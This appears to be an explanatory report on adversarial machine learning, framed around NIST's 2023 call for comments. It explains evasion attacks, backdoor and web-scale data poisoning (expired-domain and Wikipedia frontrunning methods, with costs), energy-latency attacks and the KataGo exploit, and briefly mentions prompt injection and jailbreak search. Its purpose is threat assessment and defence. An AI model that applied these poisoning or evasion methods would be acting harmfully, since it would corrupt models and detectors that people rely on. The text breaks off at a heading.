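# The newest and most threatening attacks on machine learning models at the time of NIST's 2023 call for comments

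## What did NIST ask in 2023, and how can the threat of an attack be judged?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine learning systems learn from data, and of defences against them. A few stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Someone who controls part of the data from which a company trains a model can teach that model a mistake they choose. Neither attack requires breaking into a computer in the usual sense, because the attacker uses data that the system already accepts and exploits a weakness in what it has learned.

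The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that issues technical standards and voluntary security guidance, began organising the field's vocabulary in 2019. In the draft *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (IR 8269), Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) reviewed more than a dozen earlier surveys and sorted their contents into attacks, defences and consequences. They noted that most research at the time dealt with systems that learn from labelled examples, typically to classify images. NIST's publication record (2019) gives 30 January 2020 as the deadline for comments and lists no final version.

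On 8 March 2023 NIST withdrew the old draft and published a new one by Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev of NIST. The new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), did not claim to cover everything, because a search for papers on the subject from 2021 and 2022 alone had returned more than 5,000. In the accompanying announcement, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2023), the agency asked the public four questions, including "What are the latest attacks that threaten the existing landscape of AI models?" The others concerned defences likely to last, new trends in AI and the weaknesses they might bring, and terms that need a standard meaning. NIST accepted comments for nearly seven months, until 30 September 2023, and said the long window was meant to bring outside contributions into a taxonomy that would otherwise become outdated.

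### How a model comes about, and where an attacker gets in

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. To build a spam filter, for example, developers collect emails that people have already labelled as spam or legitimate. A training program then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a score of how far the filter's outputs are from those labels. The developers check the filter on emails that were not used in training, then run it on incoming mail, which nobody has labelled. Oprea and Vassilev call these phases the training stage and the deployment stage. Generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, also go through both stages, but they learn the patterns in their training data to produce new text that resembles it. Many organisations skip the most expensive part by starting from a model that somebody else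 has trained, which they may then fine-tune, or train further on their own data.

Oprea and Vassilev sort attacks along four dimensions: the stage at which the attack happens (together with the method of learning), and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Attacks at the training stage are poisoning attacks, in which the attacker tampers with data, labels, parameters or code. Once the model is in use, the attacker can alter an input so that the model gets it wrong, which is an evasion attack, or send queries and use the answers to infer something about the training data or the model, which is a privacy attack. The method of learning matters because it can make other attacks possible. In federated learning, many participants train one shared model by sending updates to a central server, so one dishonest participant can send a poisoned update without tampering with anyone else's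 data.

The attackers' goals follow an old division in computer security. An attack on availability degrades the model for everyone, either by ruining its accuracy or by making it slow and expensive to run. An attack on integrity makes the model fail on the inputs the attacker cares about, while it continues to work well in general. Privacy attacks target information, and the draft, a little surprisingly, includes the theft of a company's model in this category along with the exposure of a patient's record.

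The list of capabilities has six entries. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code of the learning algorithm, or the inputs that reach the deployed model. Often the attacker has only query access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs. The remaining entry, "label limit", is really a restriction, because the attacker supplies training examples but somebody else decides how to label them. This happens in practice on platforms that gather samples of malicious software, where anyone can submit a suspicious file and antivirus tools then label it.

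How much the attacker knows is the last dimension.

- White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including its training data, its architecture (the way its parts fit together) and the settings its developers used.
- Black-box access means almost no knowledge. The attacker sends inputs, sees outputs and has nothing else to go on.
- Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

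Oprea and Vassilev concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but justify studying them as a test against the worst case. They consider black-box attacks the most practical, because these use interfaces that already exist for ordinary customers. An attacker with black-box access can also train a substitute model, attack the substitute with full knowledge of it, and then try the result on the real target. This often works, because different models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. Researchers call the effect transferability, and it means that keeping the parameters secret protects a model less than it might seem.

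A threat model describes an attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and a claim that an attack "works" means little without one.

### What the draft covered, and what it left open

The space given to each subject shows how the field looked at the beginning of 2023. Poisoning received eight pages, evasion seven and privacy attacks five, each with its own discussion of defences. Prompt injection, in which text steers a chatbot into output that its designers prohibited, came up in section 6.3, about a page on chatbots at the very end, where a single sentence introduced it as a recent and effective way to trigger bad behaviour. Oprea and Vassilev advised against using chatbots wherever people need to place a high degree of trust in the answers, but they did not break the attack down as they had attacks on images or malware. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) added such a breakdown to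 the final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the following January.

The draft also had two reservations relevant to NIST's question about threatening attacks, the first about likelihood. Oprea and Vassilev define risk as a measure of how far a possible event threatens an organisation or system and how severe the outcome would be, but they do not quantify likelihoods, which they consider outside the scope of their work. Tabassi and colleagues had made the same omission in 2019. They took their framework from NIST's general guide to risk assessment, which covers threats, vulnerabilities, impact and likelihood, but based their taxonomy on only the first three. They did not quantify likelihood because they expected risk to depend heavily on where an organisation used the model.

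Oprea and Vassilev also write in their closing discussion that "not all attacks are as practical as they need to be" to threaten the deployments that matter. But in their executive summary, they stress that attackers' methods have worked "under real-world conditions" and are growing more sophisticated. Both statements can be true of a field with thousands of papers. However, the draft gives readers no way to tell which attacks are practical, and someone answering NIST's question would need to know that.

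The question is hard to answer partly because NIST asked for attacks that are both recent and threatening, and these properties are independent. The draft describes a recently published class of hidden malicious functions that a supplier could plant in a model and that provably no inspection of the model could detect. These were among the newest attacks in the field, but they were theoretical, and the draft reports no incident involving them. Researchers had shown by 2004 how to trick the simple classifiers in spam filters. That attack was no longer new in 2023, but spam was still a problem.

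### Five tests of threat

An attack's likelihood is hard to measure directly, but most of what determines it can be looked up or estimated. This report uses five tests: what access the attack needs, what it costs, whether it has succeeded on a deployed system, whether real attackers are known to have used it, and how much harm it can still do once the owner has applied the available defences.

The access an attack requires limits who can carry it out. An attack that requires the model's parameters matters little if the owner keeps them on a guarded server, but a great deal if the owner has published them. The threat also depends on whether the attacker needs access once or repeatedly. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so the attacker must tamper with the training data and later with the inputs to the deployed model. According to Oprea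 and Vassilev, no other attack in the literature requires control of both.

The resources an attack requires include money, computing time, queries to the model and the share of the training data that the attacker must corrupt. Oprea and Vassilev report that recent black-box evasion techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Planting examples with false labels, the simplest way to ruin a classifier outright, requires corrupting a large proportion of the training data. These figures go out of date quickly, and they mostly fall. The original method for reconstructing personal records from published statistics needed exponentially many queries, which made it impractical for any sizeable dataset, but later work reduced this to a polynomial number. An attack that once required too many resources may therefore be worth reassessing a few years later.

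Papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions. Oprea and Vassilev complain that results on evasion and poisoning routinely can't be compared, because each team makes its own assumptions and there are few reliable benchmarks. Laboratory attacks may also skip a step that a real attacker would have to complete. For example, a program that classifies Android apps sees each app as a list of features, and a laboratory attack can adjust those features freely until the classification changes. But a real attacker must then build an app that has the adjusted features, still runs and still does its damage. Researchers have managed this for Android malware, but methods that carry over the mathematics from images unchanged tend to produce examples that could not exist. Success against a deployed system, with all its surrounding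 checks, is much stronger evidence of a threat than a high success rate on a test set.

Recorded use is the most persuasive of the five, but its absence is the least informative. Only actual incidents count as recorded use. The draft cites a Microsoft report that ranks poisoning as the most critical vulnerability of machine learning systems in production, but that ranking measures concern rather than the number of attacks. Victims may also not notice an attack. Oprea and Vassilev list the detection of ongoing attacks among the field's unsolved problems, and cite a theoretical result that detecting adversarial examples (inputs altered, often slightly, to cause an error) is about as hard as building a classifier that resists them. Detection was still a problem in 2026. Participants at a NIST workshop that year observed, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security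 Gaps*, that ordinary monitoring of networks and user accounts may miss prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Investigators also struggle to reproduce incidents, since an AI system may respond differently to similar conditions. A lack of recorded incidents should therefore lower one's estimate of the threat somewhat, and by less when the attack is hard to notice.

Judging an attack also means estimating the harm that defences fail to stop, and published claims about defences call for suspicion. Defences against evasion have a poor record. One pair of researchers got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, another team broke seven defences that worked by hiding information the attacker needs, and a third circumvented thirteen. In many of these cases the original evaluation had used weak or standard attacks, whereas the people who broke the defence used adaptive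 attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. A defence that has not faced an adaptive attack has not really been tested. Even defences that hold up have drawbacks, often lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

There may be no final defence for chatbots. In 2026 NIST announced a proof by Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails, the constraints meant to keep a model from producing forbidden content, can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof shows that a prompt that gets through exists, but not how to find it, and NIST stresses that owners can still harden a system until it is no longer easy to exploit. The threat is therefore better judged by how much damage attackers can still do with the resources they are willing to commit than by whether some attack remains possible.

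### The tests applied to a spam filter

Suppose a mail provider runs a spam filter for a million mailboxes and retrains it every week on the messages that users have marked. The provider and all the figures below are invented, but the two attacks are based on real ones.

In an evasion attack, a spammer adds words common in ordinary letters to each message to get past the filter. This takes only minimal black-box access. The spammer opens a free mailbox with the provider, sends messages to it and sees which ones reach the inbox, learning only a yes or a no from each attempt. The spammer finds a mixture that works after 400 messages and an afternoon. On the live filter, 60 of the next 100 messages get through, and complaints from users contain the same wording, which confirms that the attack is in real use. The provider then limits how much mail a new sender may send and blocks links to known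 fraudulent sites. After that, 5 in 100 get through, mostly advertisements with an occasional attempt to steal a password. The threat is real and permanent, but the provider can tolerate it.

Another attacker wants to make the filter useless and sends spam full of ordinary words, hoping that the provider will train on it. If enough of it enters the training data, the filter learns to treat everyday vocabulary as a sign of spam and starts sending legitimate mail to the junk folder. Researchers published such a poisoning attack in 2008. It assumed white-box knowledge of the filter and its training data, which an outsider would not have. At this provider, the attacker would also have to send enough spam to outweigh the legitimate mail of a million people. Suppose that nobody has recorded an attempt. The potential harm is greater than from evasion, since people would lose mail they needed, but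 the filter's accuracy would quickly drop, alerting the provider, which could exclude from the training set any message that makes the filter worse.

The poisoning attack was published four years after the other attack, but a provider that can afford only one defence should still defend against the older one.

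## How do evasion attacks fool a finished model, and do real attackers compute them?

The spammer in the invented example found a working mixture of words by trial and error. Someone who has the filter's parameters can calculate one, because the parameters determine how much each change to a message lowers its spam score. Two research groups independently worked out how to do this in 2013, and others extended the idea to speech, video and text. In an adversarial example made from an image, the change is often too small for a person to see.

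### Calculating the change

Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, whereas an evasion attack keeps them fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. Call the input x, its correct label y, the change d and the loss L. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(x + d, y), changing no input value by more than ε

The limit ε (epsilon) stands for how much the attacker can alter before somebody notices. Some attacks instead limit the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, minimises the loss for that answer.

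To solve the problem, the attacker needs the gradient, a list with one number for each input value that gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the signs of these numbers and takes a single step:

altered input = x + ε × sign(gradient)

A simple classifier shows why such a small step can be enough. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and labels the picture a stop sign if the total is above zero. For one picture, the total is +0.15. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 0.2, to −0.05, so the classifier no longer labels the picture a stop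 sign. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, typically shifting the total by about 0.006. A classifier can therefore work well on grainy pictures and still fail against a calculated pattern that is no stronger than the grain.

Neural networks are more complicated than this, because the gradient changes as the input moves and one large step may miss. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

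next input = project(current input + α × sign(gradient))

Here α is the size of a small step. "Project" means that if any value has moved more than ε from the original, the attacker moves it back to that limit. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is little computation for anyone who has the parameters. Sometimes the attacker can reuse the result of a single calculation in many attacks. Oprea and Vassilev describe universal perturbations, which are patterns that cause errors when added to most images and that also work on networks with a different architecture.

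### Attacking without the parameters

An outsider can estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. If the model returns a confidence score, the attacker can change one input value slightly and use the change in the score to estimate one entry of the gradient. For the classifier with 1,000 inputs, estimating the whole gradient takes 1,001 queries, one for the original picture and one for each input. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so a single step would need more than 150,000 queries. Better score-based attacks change many values at once, or use earlier outputs to guess which changes to try next, which is how the typical number of queries fell below 1,000.

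Many services return only a label. The attacker can then start with an input that the model already labels as the attacker wishes, such as a photograph of a speed limit sign. The attacker changes it in small random steps towards the picture of the stop sign, and undoes any step that changes the label. The picture ends up looking like a stop sign, but the model still labels it "speed limit". This was the first decision-based attack, and later versions use fewer queries because they estimate the direction of the boundary between the two labels.

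A transferred attack may need no queries to the target, and some researchers compute it on several substitute models at once. Its chance of success depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is. Researchers beat Proofpoint's commercial email protection system by training a copy of its model, studying the copy and using what they learned against the real system.

Researchers often judge black-box attacks by the number of queries they need, but this can mislead. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analysed a contest that security companies had held the year before. Contestants received ten phishing pages, fake websites for stealing passwords, and had to rewrite the code so that the pages looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past all seven, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The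 winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, limited their queries because queries decided the ranking, and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. The team with 608 queries was one person, who had finished by day 12. Whoever made 9,982 queries probably left most of the work to a script. A criminal with no ranking to consider might well prefer that approach. *Raze to the Ground*, published in October 2023, just after NIST's comment window, automated this kind of work with an optimiser that rewrites the code of phishing pages using few queries.

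Large platforms make even a modest number of queries difficult. On Facebook, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, a spam post has to get through four layers of checks. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for unusual patterns of activity. Only the fourth examines the content, with the kind of classifier that researchers usually attack. A spammer whose post disappears doesn't learn which layer caught it, and the same post may get a different response the next time. A query attack needs clear and consistent answers to make its estimates, and this system doesn't give them.

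### Defences and their price

Many defences have tried to hide the gradient, for example by adding a processing step for which no useful gradient exists. The attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defeated seven such defences, which were among nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. One attack replaced the processing step with a smooth approximation, but only while calculating the gradient. The model had remained as vulnerable as before, and standard attacks had failed only because they lacked a useful gradient.

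Adversarial training goes further by changing what the model learns. For each batch of training examples, the program runs an attack such as projected gradient descent against the current parameters. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered examples, which keep their correct labels:

choose the parameters that minimise the average, over the training data, of the highest L(x + d, y) that an allowed change d can reach

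If the attack takes ten steps, the program runs the network ten extra times for every ordinary update, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. The finished model is also usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, possibly because image classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. An attacker can alter these patterns without anyone noticing, and a model that stops using them loses the accuracy they provided.

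Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If there are two possible answers, the guarantee is:

safe radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A change whose overall length is below the safe radius cannot alter the result. In practice, the defender estimates p from a limited number of copies and uses a cautious value.

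For the classifier with 1,000 inputs, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves the total above zero in about 83% of copies, which corresponds to 0.95 standard deviations and a safe radius of 0.47. The attacker's 1,000 changes of 0.02 have a total length of 0.63, so the guarantee doesn't cover them and the attack still succeeds. Spread evenly over the photograph with 150,528 values, the same radius would allow each value to change by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. Stickers on a road sign change a few pixels by a lot and easily exceed such a radius. The defender could add more noise, but the classifier would then have to recognise pictures that are mostly noise, which would make it less accurate.

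Formal verification, in which software tries to prove that no allowed change can alter an answer, also gives guarantees but requires too much computation for large networks. In the 2025 edition of their report, Oprea and Vassilev, now with four co-authors, recommend the same three defences as in 2023. They still call it an open problem to design a model that resists evasion and stays accurate.

### A superhuman Go program that amateurs' tricks can beat

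Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go should be one of the easier places to defend a model, because a player can only place a stone or pass, so an attacker has no pixels to adjust, and the best programs are much stronger than any human. The work was recent when NIST called for comments. It was first published in November 2022 and appeared in a machine learning conference's 2023 proceedings.

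The researchers had grey-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters or compute a gradient through it. They built an attacking program that learned only from games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the attacking program looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first version learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

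When Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against the repaired program, it found a worse weakness. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits per move (roughly the number of positions it examines), KataGo plays far better than the best humans, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

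Amateurs can beat the attacking program, since it plays Go badly and has only learned to exploit KataGo's weakness. People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player who co-wrote the paper, studied the recorded games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Others have used the same trick against several other top programs. Most of the effort went into discovering the weakness, and anyone who reads about it can use it.

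KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 with a mild form of adversarial training, starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new networks. Tseng, McLean and colleagues extended this work to later versions of KataGo and a defence of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

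| KataGo network | Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Test by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023 | Five months of practice on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023 | More than twice as much such practice | 65% | 4,096 | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024 | The same, plus positions from newer attacks | 56% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
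| Experimental | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |

The attackers in the table trained for different lengths of time, so the figures don't give a clean measure of progress, but the defences appear to have made KataGo harder to beat at high levels of search without coming close to removing the weakness. Against the network from December 2023, another attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits with a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. That attacker used 6% as much computing as KataGo's training had. Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions from their nine rounds. It used less than 5% of the defender's computing and won 81% of games at 512 visits, again with a ring. The ring attack still worked when they replaced the type of neural network inside the program.

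By the tests of threat, this attack works on deployed software and takes a human player almost no effort once they know the trick, but it does almost no harm, since the loser is a Go program. The results matter more as evidence about adversarial training. Go has clear rules and few legal moves, and any human beginner can learn to see the danger to the ring. Yet after more than a year of training on such positions, KataGo still lost to new versions of the attack. A company defending an image classifier has to protect against a much larger range of inputs.

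### Inputs that waste time and energy

An attacker may also try to make a model use too much time or electricity, even if its answer is correct. Oprea and Vassilev class these energy-latency attacks as attacks on availability. These attacks suit models whose workload depends on the input. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every token takes another run through the network. The attacker therefore looks for a short input that produces a very long output.

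Attackers can force more computation from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A hard puzzle can make the model write thousands of tokens even if the final answer is one word. The attacker can send the puzzle directly or leave it in a document that the model will read for another user, who then waits longer and may also pay for the extra tokens.

In an invented example, an ordinary answer takes 500 tokens and a hidden puzzle raises this to 10,000, twenty times as many. If the owner limits each answer to 2,000 tokens, the attacker can only multiply the output by four, but some honest users with hard questions will also have their answers cut off. The damage therefore depends a good deal on the owner's settings and on who pays for the tokens.

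### Glasses, stickers and wigs

A change that works in an image file may fail once somebody prints the image and holds it in front of a camera, because distance, angle and light alter the pixels. Attackers can prepare for this by simulating many of these conditions and looking for one change that raises the average loss across them, a method called expectation over transformation.

Researchers have used physical objects to attack several kinds of vision system. One of the first attacks used printed spectacle frames, which let the wearer avoid recognition or pass for someone else. The sticker attack on road signs worked under a range of conditions. ShapeShifter, a later attack, targeted object detectors, which locate a sign in the scene as well as identify it. Detectors are harder to fool because the attack has to succeed in several overlapping regions of the picture at different scales.

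Fooling a sign classifier is not enough to cause an accident because, as Apruzzese and colleagues stress, a model is one component of a larger system and an attacker must also get past the rest. Oprea and Vassilev mention altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into the opposite lane, but the prominent real-world cases they choose involve face recognition, phishing and malware, not road signs.

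Their face recognition example comes from ID.me, which checks identities for US state agencies. In the second half of 2020, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, mostly related to pandemic unemployment benefits. People wore masks, used deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) or held up pictures and videos of somebody else. US prosecutors later said a New Jersey man had worn various wigs and got fake driving licences past the check as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

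The case shows that criminals attack systems that contain machine learning, but most of it is not adversarial machine learning in the strict sense. If a fraudster holds up a photograph of another person and the software recognises that person, the face matching has worked correctly. If the attempt succeeded, the check for a live person in front of the camera failed. A deepfake is closer to adversarial machine learning when it has to fool a model that makes that check. The wigs are closer too, since the man wore them to make face recognition fail, but they might also have fooled a human clerk. None of these methods required anyone to compute anything about the model. The figure of 80,000 counts attempts that the company found, so it is little help in estimating how many others succeeded.

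### What phishers did instead

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for computed attacks, first in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They next turned to a security company whose detector uses several image classifiers to check the logos, login forms and similar visual features of web pages.

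In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, so a human analyst had to look at them. Two of the authors went through about 4,600 of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The detector was uncertain about most of the others because they were unlike anything in its training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo.

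The phishers used simple tricks on the 100 pages. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped part of the image on 20. They stretched the logo on some pages, left out the company's name on 16 and masked part of the page on three. On one page, they misspelled "password" so that software looking for the word would miss it. Many pages combined several of these tricks. Phishers have used some of the same methods for decades against software that reads text in images. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of all 100 pages.

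Many of these pages are machine learning attacks in the strict sense, because somebody altered an input to make a classifier fail while the human victim still saw what looked like a familiar login page. But the 2025 NIST report slightly overstates the case by calling all 100 pages adversarial examples without qualification. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that the only way to know for certain how an attacker made such a page is to ask the attacker. They thought it unlikely that attackers used gradients, because blurring a logo is easier and evidently works.

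The study's findings are also limited because every page in its sample was one the detector had marked as uncertain. A highly successful attack would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, which would have kept the page out of the sample. The study would therefore probably have missed any phishers who were computing good adversarial examples in July 2022. It is strong evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but only moderate evidence that they don't use better ones.

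Later papers have often repeated the conclusion without adding new cases. In June 2023, during the comment window, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cited it to support the claim in its title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also relied on it. Both papers concern software that watches a network for intruders, and there are good independent reasons to doubt that attackers compute gradients against such software. An intruder normally cannot see the detector's parameters or query it. The detector's measurements also depend on each other, so an attacker cannot freely change one without affecting others. The 2026 paper considers the most practical attacks to be simple changes to network traffic made without knowledge of the model.

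Malware detectors are easier to study from outside because some are sold to the public. Researchers have evaded several, including one from Cylance that they fooled with a method that worked on malware in general, but Oprea and Vassilev say that these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used a gradient search of the kind that also finds jailbreaks for chatbots. The search uses the gradient to find promising positions in a file and values to put there, then tries many combinations and keeps the best. According to the same paper, a real attacker might replace the gradient step with random choices and only check how the detector responds, which would make the attack less efficient but still possible.

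Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 63% tested on images, and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers have an obvious reason to evade a classifier. One in five included experiments on a real system.

In a discussion that they quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part of an attack is building the tool rather than running the optimisation. The tool has to produce many different attacks that share no mark defenders could recognise. Berlin also asked why a company should give priority to adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already get past its defences. Dealing with the common attacks first is a sensible use of a limited budget, but only while those attacks keep working. If detectors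 become good at recognising blurred logos, phishers will have more reason to compute adversarial examples.

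## How much training data must an attacker control to poison a model?

The phishers who blurred logos had to evade a detector that was already trained, but an attacker who can add examples to the training data can change what a model learns. Researchers long measured the difficulty of this by the share of the data the attacker had to control, and even a small share of a very large dataset can be many examples. The month before NIST asked for comments, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could gain control of a useful share for as little as $60. Later experiments suggest that share may be the wrong measure, because a few hundred documents can sometimes plant a hidden behaviour regardless of the dataset's size.

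Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker wants. Availability poisoning ruins the model for everybody, as in the attack that fills the invented spam filter's training data with ordinary words. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer for one or a few inputs, such as photographs of one person. Backdoor poisoning changes the answer for any input that contains the attacker's trigger.

In the simplest attacks, the attacker gives each planted example a false label, which a person checking the data might notice. Clean-label poisoning uses correctly labelled examples, so it also works when somebody else does the labelling. Suppose the attacker wants a model to mistake one particular photograph of a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The attacker slightly alters pictures of speed limit signs, calculating the changes much as one would for an adversarial example. The changes are meant to make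 a similar network's internal representation of each picture (the list of numbers it computes before choosing a label) resemble its representation of the stop sign photograph. An annotator sees speed limit signs and labels them correctly. A model trained on these pictures learns to associate such numbers with speed limit signs, and the stop sign photograph produces similar numbers.

### From planted examples to a trigger

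*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examines the risk to customers who pay someone else to train their models. It describes two classifiers with backdoors, one for handwritten digits and one for US street signs. Such a network performs as well as the best networks without backdoors on the customer's own test examples but fails on inputs the attacker has chosen.

An invented dataset of 50,000 street signs shows how the planted examples do this. The attacker adds a small yellow square to 500 pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". The developer trains on everything as usual. After a while, the model recognises signs well and gives the label of a typical clean picture a probability of 99%. But it still takes the 500 altered pictures for ordinary stop signs and gives "speed limit" a probability of only 1%. The usual loss for one picture is:

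loss = −ln(probability of the given label)

A clean picture then contributes 0.01 to the loss and an altered one 4.6. The 49,500 clean pictures contribute about 500 and the 500 altered ones about 2,300, so 1% of the data accounts for over 80% of the remaining loss. The training program can remove the altered pictures' share by making the model treat the yellow square as strong evidence for "speed limit". Treating every stop sign as a speed limit sign wouldn't work, because the loss on clean stop signs would rise. No clean picture contains the square, so the model's accuracy on clean pictures doesn't suffer, and a developer who tests it only on those will find nothing wrong. Once the model is in use, the attacker can make it mistake a real stop sign for a speed limit sign by putting a yellow sticker on the sign.

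### Buying expired domains

Researchers had published hundreds of papers on what poisoned data does to a model, but they assumed that the attacker could get the data into the training set. Carlini and colleagues asked how an outsider would do that.

Large datasets of captioned pictures usually don't contain the pictures, because of storage costs and privacy and copyright problems. The maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and people who train on the dataset download the pictures from the original sites. But some of those sites have since closed, and anyone can register a domain name that its owner has stopped paying for and put any picture at the listed address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainers saw one picture and later users receive another. The attacker can't change the captions, but can use them to choose which domains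 to buy.

The table gives the share of pictures on expired domains in five of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, and the minimum share that an attacker could have controlled for $1,000.

| Dataset | Year | Pictures listed | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 | Number of pictures available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
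| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could buy enough expired domains for $60 a year to control 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones have them too. Compiling COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total.

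Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests they received, answering each with "not found". Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also tested the effect of poisoning on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 pictures from domains that were for sale. That is 0.00025% of the dataset, one-fortieth of the share an attacker could control for $60. A model trained on this copy gave a target picture the wrong label the researchers had chosen in 60% of cases. Attempts to get a harmless picture flagged as unsafe succeeded over 90% of the time.

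Their other attack, frontrunning poisoning, needs control of a page only briefly. Anyone can insert false text into Wikipedia, though editors often remove it within minutes. But developers train on snapshots of the site, and Wikipedia makes these on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in order of their identification numbers. The copying runs at a steady speed and its starting time is public, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach an article:

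expected copying time = start of this snapshot + (copying time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

Carlini and colleagues found that, even with all the uncertainties, an attacker could usually place an edit within an hour of the copying. About 32% of corrections take longer than that, and a correction made after the copying doesn't change the snapshot. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They made no edits, and they expect that limits on editing speed and bans on suspicious addresses would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

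After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six of the datasets added a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone alters it. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains, an option to check the hashes. Three large new datasets still came out without hashes in 2023, after the attack was public. The researchers told Wikipedia about the frontrunning attack and suggested ways to prevent it.

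### A fixed share or a fixed number?

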